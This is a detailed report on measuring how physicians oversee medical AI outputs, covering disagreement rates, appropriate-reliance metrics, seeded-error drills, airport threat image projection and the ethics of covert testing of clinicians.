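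Disagreement rate = *c*(1 − *a*) + *wa*

Many combinations of *c* and *w* give the same total, so one can infer little about either from the total. The table shows four imaginary radiologists who each review 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overridden | Disagreement rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 100 of 100 | 0 of 1,900 | 5% | 100% |
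| Mixed judgement | 50 of 100 | 50 of 1,900 | 5% | 95% |
| Random overrides | 5 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 5% | 90.5% |
| Few overrides, mostly right | 15 of 100 | 5 of 1,900 | 1% | 95.5% |

Kottler's rule would flag only the last radiologist, who is more accurate than two of the three who pass. A conversation with her might still be useful, since she misses 85 of the 100 errors. But if it only persuaded her to override more often, her patients could be worse off.

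Real radiologists with similar rates also seem to work in different ways. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used the tool's logs to see how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. The radiologists who did this least often (for 8% of alerts) and those who did it most often (45%) both agreed with 81% of alerts, while those in between agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the first group was bypassing the alerts and the second was checking them closely. Cursor movements are a crude measure of attention, which the disagreement rate doesn't measure.

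To measure the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate, a hospital has to establish the correct answer for a sample of cases, perhaps through an expert panel or later test results. Reviewing only the overrides, which are few, would miss the AI errors that physicians accepted. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) reports that organisational researchers have settled on the override rate and "override accuracy" as core indicators of well-calibrated trust. If override accuracy means the share of overrides that were right, the last radiologist in the table would score 75%, the highest of the three imperfect radiologists, despite missing most of the errors. In a blog post, *The Medical AI Safety Checklist Clinicians Need*, the physician Caplan recommends sampling accepted outputs as well, because a low override rate can conceal automation bias.

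The sample has to be large. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a hospital would have to check about 400 of a physician's cases to find 20 AI errors. If the physician caught ten of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Planting known errors, the subject of the next section, avoids this search.

### Recording the physician's first opinion

The formulas for expected disagreement apply to physicians who have not seen the AI's output, but hospitals usually record only the decision a physician makes after seeing it. Seeing the output can change a physician's opinion, as it seems to have done for the readers in the Nottingham mammography study. A low disagreement rate in these records can therefore mean that the physician agreed with the AI from the start or switched to its answer after seeing it.

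Michael Bernstein, who worked on the juror experiment, suggested to AJMC (2026) that radiologists read images twice, first without AI and then with it. This would take more of their time, so a hospital might do it only for a sample of images. When the first opinion and the AI conflict on a yes/no question, the record would separate four outcomes: the radiologist keeps the first opinion and is right or wrong, or changes it and is right or wrong.

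| First opinion | AI output | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance ("misuse") |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct acceptance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance ("disuse") |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which recorded people's initial answers. They warn against judging reliance by how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer, because neither rate accounts for who was right. About half of the studies instead calculated how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Only two of the 22 studies tested people with relevant expertise, so researchers have rarely tried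 these measures with professionals.

If nobody recorded people's first opinions, researchers can estimate how often people abandoned them by comparing those who used AI with a group that worked without it, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did for some of its data. If 40% of the unaided group disagrees with an AI output and 10% of the aided group does, about three quarters of the aided people who would have disagreed must have accepted it. This estimate applies to the group and can't be used to judge an individual physician.

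#### The appropriate-reliance metric

In *Calibrating Reliance*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Participants interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. They gave a first opinion, saw advice from an AI that was about 80% accurate, and made a final decision.

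The AI contradicted the first opinion in 27% of cases, and participants kept their own answer in about 72% of these conflicts. The final disagreement rate was therefore roughly 19%, which is very close to what Kottler's reasoning would lead us to expect for a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, so a department that looked only at this rate would have seen nothing wrong.

The individual decisions were much less reassuring. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they usually kept their answer, and the odds that they changed it were about a fifth of the odds that they did not. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they were roughly twice as likely to keep their wrong answer as to change it. The paper's text and table give slightly different pooled values, but both show the same pattern.

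Under-reliance was therefore the larger problem in these experiments, while Kottler's example concerns a radiologist who accepts too much of the AI's advice. Asking for a first opinion may have contributed, because people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. If so, the same step could change the behaviour that a hospital is trying to measure.

Cabitza and colleagues combine these outcomes into one score, the appropriate-reliance metric. It is the share of all cases in which one of the following happens:

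- The clinician drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one.
- The clinician keeps a correct answer against wrong advice.
- The clinician and the AI are both wrong at first, but the clinician's final answer is right.
- All three answers are right, and the clinician's confidence rises.
- All three answers are wrong, and the clinician's confidence falls.

The pooled score was 28%, ranging from 17% for heart tracings to 39% for spinal X-rays. Cabitza and colleagues classify scores below 30% as poor and scores of at least 60% as excellent. But a score of 28% does not mean that clinicians relied on the AI inappropriately in the other 72% of cases. A clinician who is always right and always fully confident, working with an AI that is 80% accurate, would score 20%, which is also poor on this scale. She would correctly override the AI in 20% of cases and agree with it in the rest, but the cases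 of agreement would not count because her confidence could not rise. The counts of misuse and disuse are more useful than the combined score.

#### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of losing accuracy. It defines reliance as how often a person's final decision follows the AI when their first opinion differed from the AI's output. It leaves out cases where the two match, because nobody can tell which one the person followed. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

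"Reliance loss" is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and "discrimination loss" is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. To calculate them, Guo and colleagues imagine a second ideal decision-maker, who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does but chooses the best cases for it. The reliance loss is the difference in performance between the two ideal decision-makers, and the discrimination loss is the difference between the second one and the real person.

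If an AI is 95% accurate, a physician is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they would conflict on 140 of 1,000 scans. The AI would be right on 95 of these and the physician on 45. Accepting every AI output would give 95% accuracy. If each scan contained enough information to show who was right, an ideal decision-maker would reach 99.5%, missing only the five scans on which both were wrong.

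| | Follows the AI in | Final disagreement rate | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician who chooses at random | 95 of 140 conflicts | 4.5% | 93.4% | 0 points | 6.1 points |
| Physician who rarely overrides, but always rightly | 130 of 140 conflicts | 1% | 96% | 3.5 points | 0 points |

The first physician follows the AI just as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but still does worse than someone who accepts every output. This physician needs to learn which outputs to doubt. The second physician has excellent judgement but uses it too rarely, and might benefit from encouragement to trust it. Kottler's rule would lead to a conversation only with the second physician, although the first would benefit from one too.

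Guo and colleagues found the first pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from accepting the wrong recommendations. General warnings about over-reliance would probably not have helped them much, but information about where the AI fails might have.

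In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. A hospital should check whether its AI has a similar advantage over its physicians before it sets a target for disagreement, because there may then be few useful overrides to make.

The framework needs more data than most hospitals have. It requires a first opinion and the correct answer for each case, as well as a value for each kind of outcome. A missed clot can kill, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment, so a good physician might reject more of the AI's negative results than accuracy alone would justify. The ideal decision-maker's score is also hard to estimate when every patient is different, and Guo and colleagues can only put upper and lower limits on it. Their method assumes a choice between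 two answers, so it would not suit a drug dose, which a physician can set between their own first choice and the AI's.

### When physicians know that someone is counting

A physician who knows the target disagreement rate can meet it without getting better at catching errors. Suppose a radiologist who accepts every AI output is warned about it and starts overriding four in every 100 at random. Accuracy on a yes/no question would fall from 95% to 91.4%. A real radiologist would more likely override borderline findings, where nobody could prove the override wrong. That would do less harm, but the disagreement rate would look acceptable while serious errors still got through.

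A radiologist could also raise the disagreement rate through the wording of reports. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used software to extract each diagnosis from the radiologist's written report. If a hospital did the same, a phrase such as "a small clot cannot be excluded" might count as agreement or disagreement depending on how the software classified it, and radiologists could learn which phrases count as disagreement.

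Physicians may also face pressure to accept the AI's recommendations. Caplan warns against performance targets that quietly reward acceptance. A hospital rewards acceptance even without a target if it asks physicians to justify every override but never an acceptance.

The better measures also have weaknesses. A physician judged only on the catch rate could do well by overriding everything. One who dislikes recording a first opinion can enter a careless one and think the case through only after seeing the AI's output. The appropriate-reliance metric is especially easy to inflate. The perfect clinician who scored 20% could score 100% by reporting slightly less than full confidence at first and full confidence whenever the AI agreed.

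These predictions are based on incentives, but they are good reasons to use the disagreement rate to choose which cases to review, and not to decide pay or discipline. The reviewer should then look at the scans, including some on which the physician and the AI agreed.

A department could also check whether radiologists disagree more often where the tool is known to be weak, such as on scans blurred by movement. A radiologist who overrides 5% of outputs on both blurred and sharp scans is probably missing errors, although the overall rate looks right. A higher rate on blurred scans is harder to fake than a single overall percentage, because the radiologist at least has to look at each scan to see whether it is blurred.

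## Seeded test cases and what they measure

A seeded case is a case or AI output with a known error that a hospital has placed among a physician's real work. For example, the hospital might change a dose in an AI-drafted reply to a patient and see whether the physician corrects it before sending the reply. The hospital can write 20 such errors instead of searching hundreds of real outputs for natural ones.

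Routine safety reports are a poor substitute for seeded test cases. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs the human factors centre at the hospital group MedStar Health, calls his own group's reporting system for AI problems "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI caused a problem. If nobody notices that a physician has accepted a wrong output, nobody reports it. To calculate a catch rate, a hospital must know how many wrong outputs its physicians saw, and it has that number for seeded cases but not from reports.

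Seeded errors measure only how often physicians catch wrong outputs. To measure how often physicians override correct outputs, a hospital also needs some outputs it knows are correct. It could mix these in too, preferably surprising ones.

### What physicians know about the test

Hospitals can present known cases in three ways, which differ in how much the physician knows.

| Form | What the physician knows | Example |
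|---|---|---|
| Open test set | These are all test cases | A radiologist reads 100 known mammograms in one sitting |
| Announced programme with hidden cases | The hospital plants cases, but not which ones | An airport adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags |
| Wholly covert test | Nothing | A hospital alters AI drafts without telling any physician that it does so |

An open test set is the easiest to run. All the physicians can answer the same cases, so their scores are comparable, and no patient's care depends on the answers. The test can also run outside the hospital's live record system. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated environment like this for early testing of AI tools that handle patients' messages. But physicians who know they are taking a test may check more carefully than usual.

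An announced programme avoids most of this problem, because physicians can't be on their guard for every case all year. A covert test also keeps physicians from expecting errors in general, but it probably can't stay secret for long, because the hospital has to tell physicians when they miss a planted error, and physicians talk to each other. Hiding the programme also raises consent questions that announcing it can largely avoid.

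### The same mammograms at work and in a laboratory

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in visual search experiments summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They could look at each image for as long as they wanted, so a time limit did not cause the misses.

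Cancer is rare in breast screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, there are probably three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. To test whether this rarity affects experts at work, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital.

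The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. The researchers gave each mammogram a false name, date of birth and requisition number, and kept the radiologists' readings out of the official records. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Nobody reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

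| | Hidden in routine work | Open laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

At work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight. All 15 were therefore visible, though some were hard to see. The researchers had deliberately included mammograms that other radiologists had read as clear one or two years before a later scan revealed the cancer.

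The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting, but interruptions and fatigue could explain part of it. Whatever the reason, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the open session than they had at work, so an open test set could make a hospital's checks look much safer than they are.

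The study was about missed cancers, not wrong AI outputs, but errors by an accurate AI system are also rare, and physicians may miss them for the same reason. If so, most catch rates from experiments on medical AI are too high. In the Imperial study and Dratsch's mammography experiment, for example, the AI advice was wrong far more often than advice from a system a hospital would knowingly buy.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method for routine audits, although they found it laborious to set up by hand. An audit would need different feedback, because radiologists in the study learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. Those who missed a cancer were not told at the time.

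### Planted weapons at airports

Airports routinely use seeded test cases. Their software, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. Airports add these images to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags.

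Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the planted images give officers feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Under European Union rules, officers who find too few of the planted weapons must take extra training and pass a test before returning to screening.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers caught 88% of the weapons that software had added to images of bags and of loose items in trays. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images and found that about a third looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the tray images but only 8% of the bag images. Weapons in unrealistic images are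 probably easier to spot, so the 88% is likely to overstate the share of real weapons officers would find.

A larger study supports this. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 tests in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers caught 79% of the auditors and a higher share of the planted images. Officers who scored higher on the images were also more likely to catch auditors, with the odds rising by almost half for each standard deviation in image score.

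The scores are therefore better for comparing officers than for predicting how many real threats each would catch, and the same would probably be true of physicians. A planted error in an AI draft might stand out because its style is different or it contradicts the rest of the message. A hospital could make its seeded errors more realistic by reusing mistakes its system has made with other patients.

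A programme that tests physicians with seeded cases would need a steady supply of new ones. In Buser's study of airport security officers, the average catch rate rose over four years, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of its test images every year. The researchers could not tell whether the officers had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the images.

### Whether planted cases make people more careful

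Airports also plant weapons in the hope that officers who find them more often will keep looking for them. Finding more targets can mean either of two things, though. A person may have become better at telling a target from its background, or may only have become readier to report one. Researchers measure the ability to tell them apart with a figure called *d′*:

*d′* = z(share of targets found) − z(share of clear cases wrongly flagged)

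Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The radiologists in Evans's study had a *d′* of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory. They were more willing to report cancer in the laboratory, but they also seem to have been better at recognising it.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. In the Australian programme they considered, two radiologists read every mammogram. Chen and Howe proposed that one radiologist read each mammogram and spend the time saved on many extra images that always contained a target. In two laboratory experiments with 34 volunteers each, targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and the extra images raised the overall share to 44%. The volunteers knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

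In the first experiment, volunteers searched for a rotated letter T. With planted targets, they took 22.8 seconds on average to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. In the second experiment, which used blurred discs that looked more like tumours, planted targets led volunteers to find more real targets but also raise more false alarms. Their *d′* was about the same as under double reading.

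Chen and Howe concluded that their method was not worth trying in a clinic. But they compared it with having two readers per image, and it matched double reading for the same amount of work, so it was not a complete failure. Their experiments don't show what planted targets would add for a physician who works alone, as most physicians checking AI outputs do.

Other experiments used short bursts of images, half of which contained targets. Chen and Howe report that these bursts improved *d′* for professional baggage screeners and for cytologists, who examine cervical smears for abnormal cells. In an earlier experiment with simulated baggage, bursts had only made people more willing to report a target. The effect of a burst seems to wear off within a few dozen images.

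Known cases can also give a more precise estimate of a reader's miss rate, as an example from cervical screening shows. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes the usual quality check, in which someone re-examines 10% of the slides first judged negative, or those from high-risk patients. Suppose a cytologist examines 10,000 slides, of which 100 are abnormal, and misses 20 of those 100. Re-examining a random tenth of the negative slides would find only about two of the missed slides, even if the second reader made no mistakes, so the laboratory would have a very rough estimate of the cytologist's miss rate. If it instead slipped in 50 slides known to be abnormal, it could expect the same cytologist to miss about ten of them.

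### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes using seeded errors to test people who work with AI. It defines users as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes a real AI system's output worse and checks whether the user follows it. Hunter and colleagues compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send employees to see who falls for them.

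A drill has five steps:

1. **Decide what to get wrong.** The error must be subtle enough that a careless user could miss it, but serious enough to make the output worse than the user's own work. Where accuracy matters most, a small error is enough. Where speed also matters, the organisation has to decide how bad an output must be before it is no longer worth the time saved. If it can't decide, it can plant errors of several sizes and see which ones people miss.
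2. **Assess the risk.** Unannounced drills during normal work are the most realistic and the most dangerous. A manager can time them to avoid emergencies, or let some doctors suspend them. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, drills belong only in a training environment.
3. **Run the drill.** Users who reject the planted error pass.
4. **Check for harm.** Investigators correct anything that went wrong because of the error, explain the drill to the user and watch for side effects, such as anxious staff or users who start rejecting good advice.
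5. **Respond to failures.** A first failure leads to a warning and repeated failures to a course. If many people fail, the organisation should consider redesigning the work or even removing the AI.

Hunter and colleagues apply these steps to doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. They suggest adding a small but medically important error to perhaps one draft in a thousand. The email system would stop the doctor from sending anything during the drill, so the error could not reach a patient. Most of these emails are not urgent, so a short delay should do little harm, and doctors could suspend the drills when a message needed an immediate answer. If a doctor tried to send the altered draft, the system would flag them as potentially over-reliant on the AI and immediately tell them about the mistake.

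The timing of the block matters, although the proposal doesn't discuss it. If the send button stopped working when the draft opened, the doctor would know that something was wrong with the draft. The system should therefore block it only after the doctor presses send.

A drill also can't fully test for over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, because it doesn't show what the doctor would have written alone. They assume that doctors generally give reliable information, which makes most missed errors look like over-reliance. A hospital could check this by asking a few other doctors to answer the same messages without a draft. If they made the same mistake, the missed error would suggest a gap in knowledge that more careful checking would not fix.

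#### The trial that Hunter and colleagues suggest

The paper is a proposal and reports no results, but it outlines a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and a second would have AI advice. A third would have the same advice, except that it would be deliberately wrong on one or two questions that did not count towards the score. Students in the third group would learn immediately whether they had accepted the wrong advice, then continue with the test.

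The researchers would then compare the two groups that received AI advice. If the drill worked, the group that did it should get fewer questions wrong because of bad advice. If that group's overall score fell, the drill might have taught students to reject good advice too. Hunter and colleagues also suggest an optional fourth group that would see the planted errors but receive no feedback, to show whether the feedback made the difference.

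This would be a medical version of the Berlin experiment in which one early mistake made engineering students less likely to follow wrong advice later. It would test the effect of a drill under favourable conditions, because the students would face the remaining questions within the same hour. In the email proposal, a doctor would typically wait more than a month for the next drill.

The suggested measure of over-reliance is also weak. It is the number of questions that more students answered correctly without AI than with it. With 50 students per group, chance alone would put the unaided group ahead on nearly half of the questions where the advice made no difference. It would be better to choose in advance the questions on which the AI was wrong and compare how many of them each group got right.

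### Errors in a simulated inbox

An experiment published in 2025 gives some idea of what drills on patient messages might find. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- a typing error in the name of a drug
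- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. Only one physician corrected all four. Only five addressed a child's ketoacidosis, although that draft was probably the most dangerous.

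The participants thought much more highly of the AI than their results justified. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each wrong draft unchanged. Since 65% to 75% missed each error, another 20% to 40% must have edited the message and left the error in. This is a problem for hospitals that treat edits as evidence of checking. If a physician missed the error in a dangerous message but made the greeting friendlier, software that tracks edits would still record a disagreement with the AI.

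The inbox was simulated. Physicians might read more carefully when a real child is ill, or less carefully at the end of a full day in clinic, when serious errors are likely to be much rarer than four in 18. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes when writing their own replies.

MedStar Health, some of whose researchers worked on the experiment, is building a recurring test of its AI tools. In Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani compares it to Leapfrog's existing evaluation of clinical decision support software. MedStar's test would assess the tools rather than the physicians who check them, which fits his view that people are generally bad at this kind of vigilance. He says that 75% of physicians missed the error in such messages, but that is the figure for the error missed most often of the four, and the average was closer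 to two thirds.

AI drafts in real inboxes also contain natural errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. If a tool's drafts are often wrong, a hospital can measure how often its physicians catch natural errors by reviewing a modest sample of sent messages. Seeding is most useful for rare but dangerous errors, such as a missed emergency, because even a large sample of real messages might not contain one.

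### Seven drills a year

If a hospital altered one AI draft in every thousand, it would learn very little about any individual physician. Suppose a physician reviews 30 drafts a day on 220 working days a year. That makes 6,600 drafts a year, about seven of them altered. If the physician catches five of the seven, the catch rate is 71%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether the physician misses most errors or almost none.

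Even this estimate assumes a busy inbox. AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* reports that US patients wrote an average of 2.5 portal messages each in 2025. At that rate, about 2,640 patients would produce 6,600 messages, and a physician with 1,500 patients would face fewer than four drills a year.

Seven drills can't reliably separate good physicians from poor ones. A physician who catches half of all errors has a 23% chance of catching at least five of seven, while one who catches 90% has a 15% chance of catching five or fewer. Hunter and colleagues suggest flagging a physician after any missed error, a rule that would flag the 90% physician at least once in seven drills about 52% of the time.

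A single miss may be weak evidence about the person who made it. *Errors in visual search* suggests that missing a clearly visible target may be almost entirely a matter of chance, so the same person might well find it on another day.

Airports have much more data. In Buser's study, the average officer saw 345 planted weapons every six months. The researchers calculated how many an officer must see for the score to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill. They recommend reliability of at least 0.7 for a first impression and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory training.

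| Reliability | Planted images needed per officer (average) | Years needed at 6.6 drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 214 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 481 | 73 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because physicians may differ from one another more or less than security officers do. The study also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long has:

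New reliability = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

A reliability of 0.7 with 125 tests falls to about 0.12 with seven, so nearly 90% of the variation in physicians' annual scores would be noise.

A hospital could plant errors more often. To measure a catch rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points, it would need around 80 drills per physician. That would mean altering one draft in 80, or running a drill about every three working days. The drills would then take up noticeable time and might change the behaviour they were meant to measure.

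#### Pooling by department

The simplest alternative is to pool the results of a whole department. Twenty physicians with 6,600 drafts each would together face about 132 drills a year. If they caught 94 of them, the department's catch rate would also be 71%, but the confidence interval would run only from about 63% to 79%. Evans and colleagues could not control which radiologist read which planted case, so they pooled their results as if the whole practice were one reader. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, advise airports to combine results before judging individual officers.

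Pooling results across physicians is the better choice whenever the hospital wants to know whether its checks work rather than which physicians are failing at them. If a department catches 71% of planted errors, the hospital can decide whether missing the other 29% is acceptable for that tool. It can also compare results before and after a change, such as a training session or a new screen layout. With 132 drills in each of two years, it would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 85%, but would probably miss a rise to 75%.

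The hospital can also divide pooled results by kind of error. If the 132 drills covered four kinds equally, there would be 33 of each. The department might find that its physicians catch 90% of wrong doses but only 40% of missed emergencies. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital could use it to decide what to teach or which messages to keep away from the AI.

Individual results are still useful to the physicians themselves. Someone who has just tried to send a dangerous draft can learn from it, even if one miss proves nothing about their usual performance. The hospital can tell them privately without keeping a score. If it needs to compare individuals, it could give everyone the same open test of 80 or 100 cases, and use hidden cases to estimate how much worse the department does at work than on the test.

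## Risks and costs of testing physicians covertly

Hidden test cases show how physicians check AI outputs when they do not know they are being tested. To run them, a hospital has to deliberately put errors into clinical software and mislead its staff. This could endanger patients and damage physicians' trust in their employer, and it may not make anyone more careful.

### How a planted error could reach a patient

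In the drill that Hunter and colleagues propose, the email system stops a physician from sending an altered draft to a patient, but the error can still spread in other ways.

| How the error could spread | Barrier | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The physician sends the draft | The system blocks it and reveals the error at once | The block fails |
| The physician reads the draft, then phones the patient or changes a prescription | The system reveals the error as soon as the physician leaves the draft | The physician has already acted |
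| A nurse or another physician opens the draft | Only the tested physician can see the altered version | The physician repeats the error to a colleague |
| The software saves the draft in the patient's record | The hospital stores altered drafts elsewhere | The physician pastes the text into a note |
| The drill delays the reply | Physicians can suspend drills, and the system cancels any drill left unfinished | The message was more urgent than it looked |

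Even a reliable block would sometimes fail. Suppose a hospital with 500 physicians runs 3,300 drills a year and the physicians miss 29% of the planted errors, as in the earlier example. The block would have to stop about 960 dangerous messages a year. If it failed once in 1,000 times, roughly one planted error a year would reach a patient.

Hunter and colleagues suggest saving effort by instructing the language model to make the mistakes itself. In their example, GPT-4o mini usually answers a question about an abnormal heart sound correctly, but names the wrong heart condition when instructed to mislead the user. In live work, a clinician should approve each altered draft, because otherwise nobody would know in advance how dangerous the mistake was. The original draft may also contain an unplanned error, so the system should not present it as correct after the drill.

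Using fictitious patients removes most of the danger. Evans's team used invented identities for its planted mammograms, and a hospital could use them for test messages too. This is the only defensible way to test for missed emergencies, because no hospital should give a physician a falsely reassuring draft about a real child with ketoacidosis. But family doctors often know their patients and might notice one they don't recognize, so the method would work better in an inbox that many physicians share.

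Fictitious patients also take up time that real ones need. Meng, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma*, warn that unannounced standardised patients, trained actors who visit clinics as patients, may take appointments from people who are ill. They also warn that records of the visits could get mixed up with the actors' own medical records.

#### Where live tests are indefensible

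Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people work under time pressure, face open-ended or irreversible decisions, or have few safeguards. Non-urgent messages and retrospective reads are fairly safe by this standard. In a retrospective read, a radiologist rereads an old scan with an altered AI output while the original report still guides the patient's care.

Live tests of sepsis alerts, drug infusions or emergency stroke scans are indefensible because a delay of minutes can cause lasting harm. Hiding a genuine alert would be especially dangerous because a physician who sees no alert may do nothing, and so never press the button that would reveal the test.

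For these uses, the hospital should test physicians in a simulation lab. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of sleep deprivation, whose effects on surgeons and anaesthetists researchers have studied in simulation. Such studies might be unacceptable with real patients.

### Deception and consent

Physicians argued about covert tests long before they had AI drafts to check. In 2008, the American Medical Association's ethics council proposed endorsing "secret shopper" patients, who would report on the care they received. According to AMN Healthcare, the council set four conditions:

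- Physicians and staff would receive a warning in advance.
- Nobody would use the results to punish them.
- The results would never be the only basis for evaluating a clinician.
- The visits would not interfere with real patients' care.

Some of the association's delegates objected anyway. California Healthline's *Doctors Urge American Medical Association To Reject ‘Secret Shoppers’* reports that Howard Chodash, a gastroenterologist, called the practice "grossly unethical". Rex Greene, a member of the ethics panel, replied that it could show physicians problems they were not aware of. The council withdrew its report after a meeting later that year and issued no opinion, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

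*Case and Commentary* (2008), an article in the association's ethics journal, argues that deceit in daily practice would worsen a crisis in medical professionalism. The best reply is that more open methods miss too much. Collins, Moles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales* that records can be incomplete, people may misreport what they did, and observation can change their behaviour.

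Research ethics committees have sometimes accepted this argument. For *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, two committees let researchers send actors to health providers without the providers' consent. They reasoned that asking for consent could have exposed the actors, and that the risk to everyone involved was minimal. *Tuberculosis care quality in urban Nigeria* received a similar waiver.

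These waivers give a hospital only limited support for covert testing. The researchers wanted to measure the quality of care, but a hospital has to identify a physician to tell them about a missed error. A hospital can also announce that it runs tests without revealing which cases are planted, so it has less reason to keep the whole programme secret.

#### Whether a general warning spoils the test

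In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, Cheo, Ge and colleagues (2020) sent healthy students to 96 private clinics in Jinan, China, to describe the symptoms of a mild cold. They then told half the clinics that an anonymous patient would visit to assess their care, and sent students again three weeks later. Drugs have no clear benefit for a cold, but selling them is often these clinics' main source of income.

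| Clinics that prescribed any drug | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Not warned | 93.8% | 100% |

Cheo and colleagues conclude that the warning reduced prescribing. However, the warned clinics prescribed about as often as before, and the gap widened because the other clinics prescribed more. On the second visit, the warned clinics were also somewhat more likely to prescribe antibiotics than the others (68.1% versus 57.4%), though this difference could be due to chance. The warning therefore seems to have changed little, which suggests that announcing tests is unlikely to spoil them or to improve care by itself.

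A physician writing in *AMA Report (3) Secret Shopper “Patients”* (2008) objects that a warning about secret shoppers would put him on guard with almost any new patient. Suspicion of patients harms care, but hospitals want physicians to be somewhat suspicious of AI drafts, as long as they do not start rejecting good ones.

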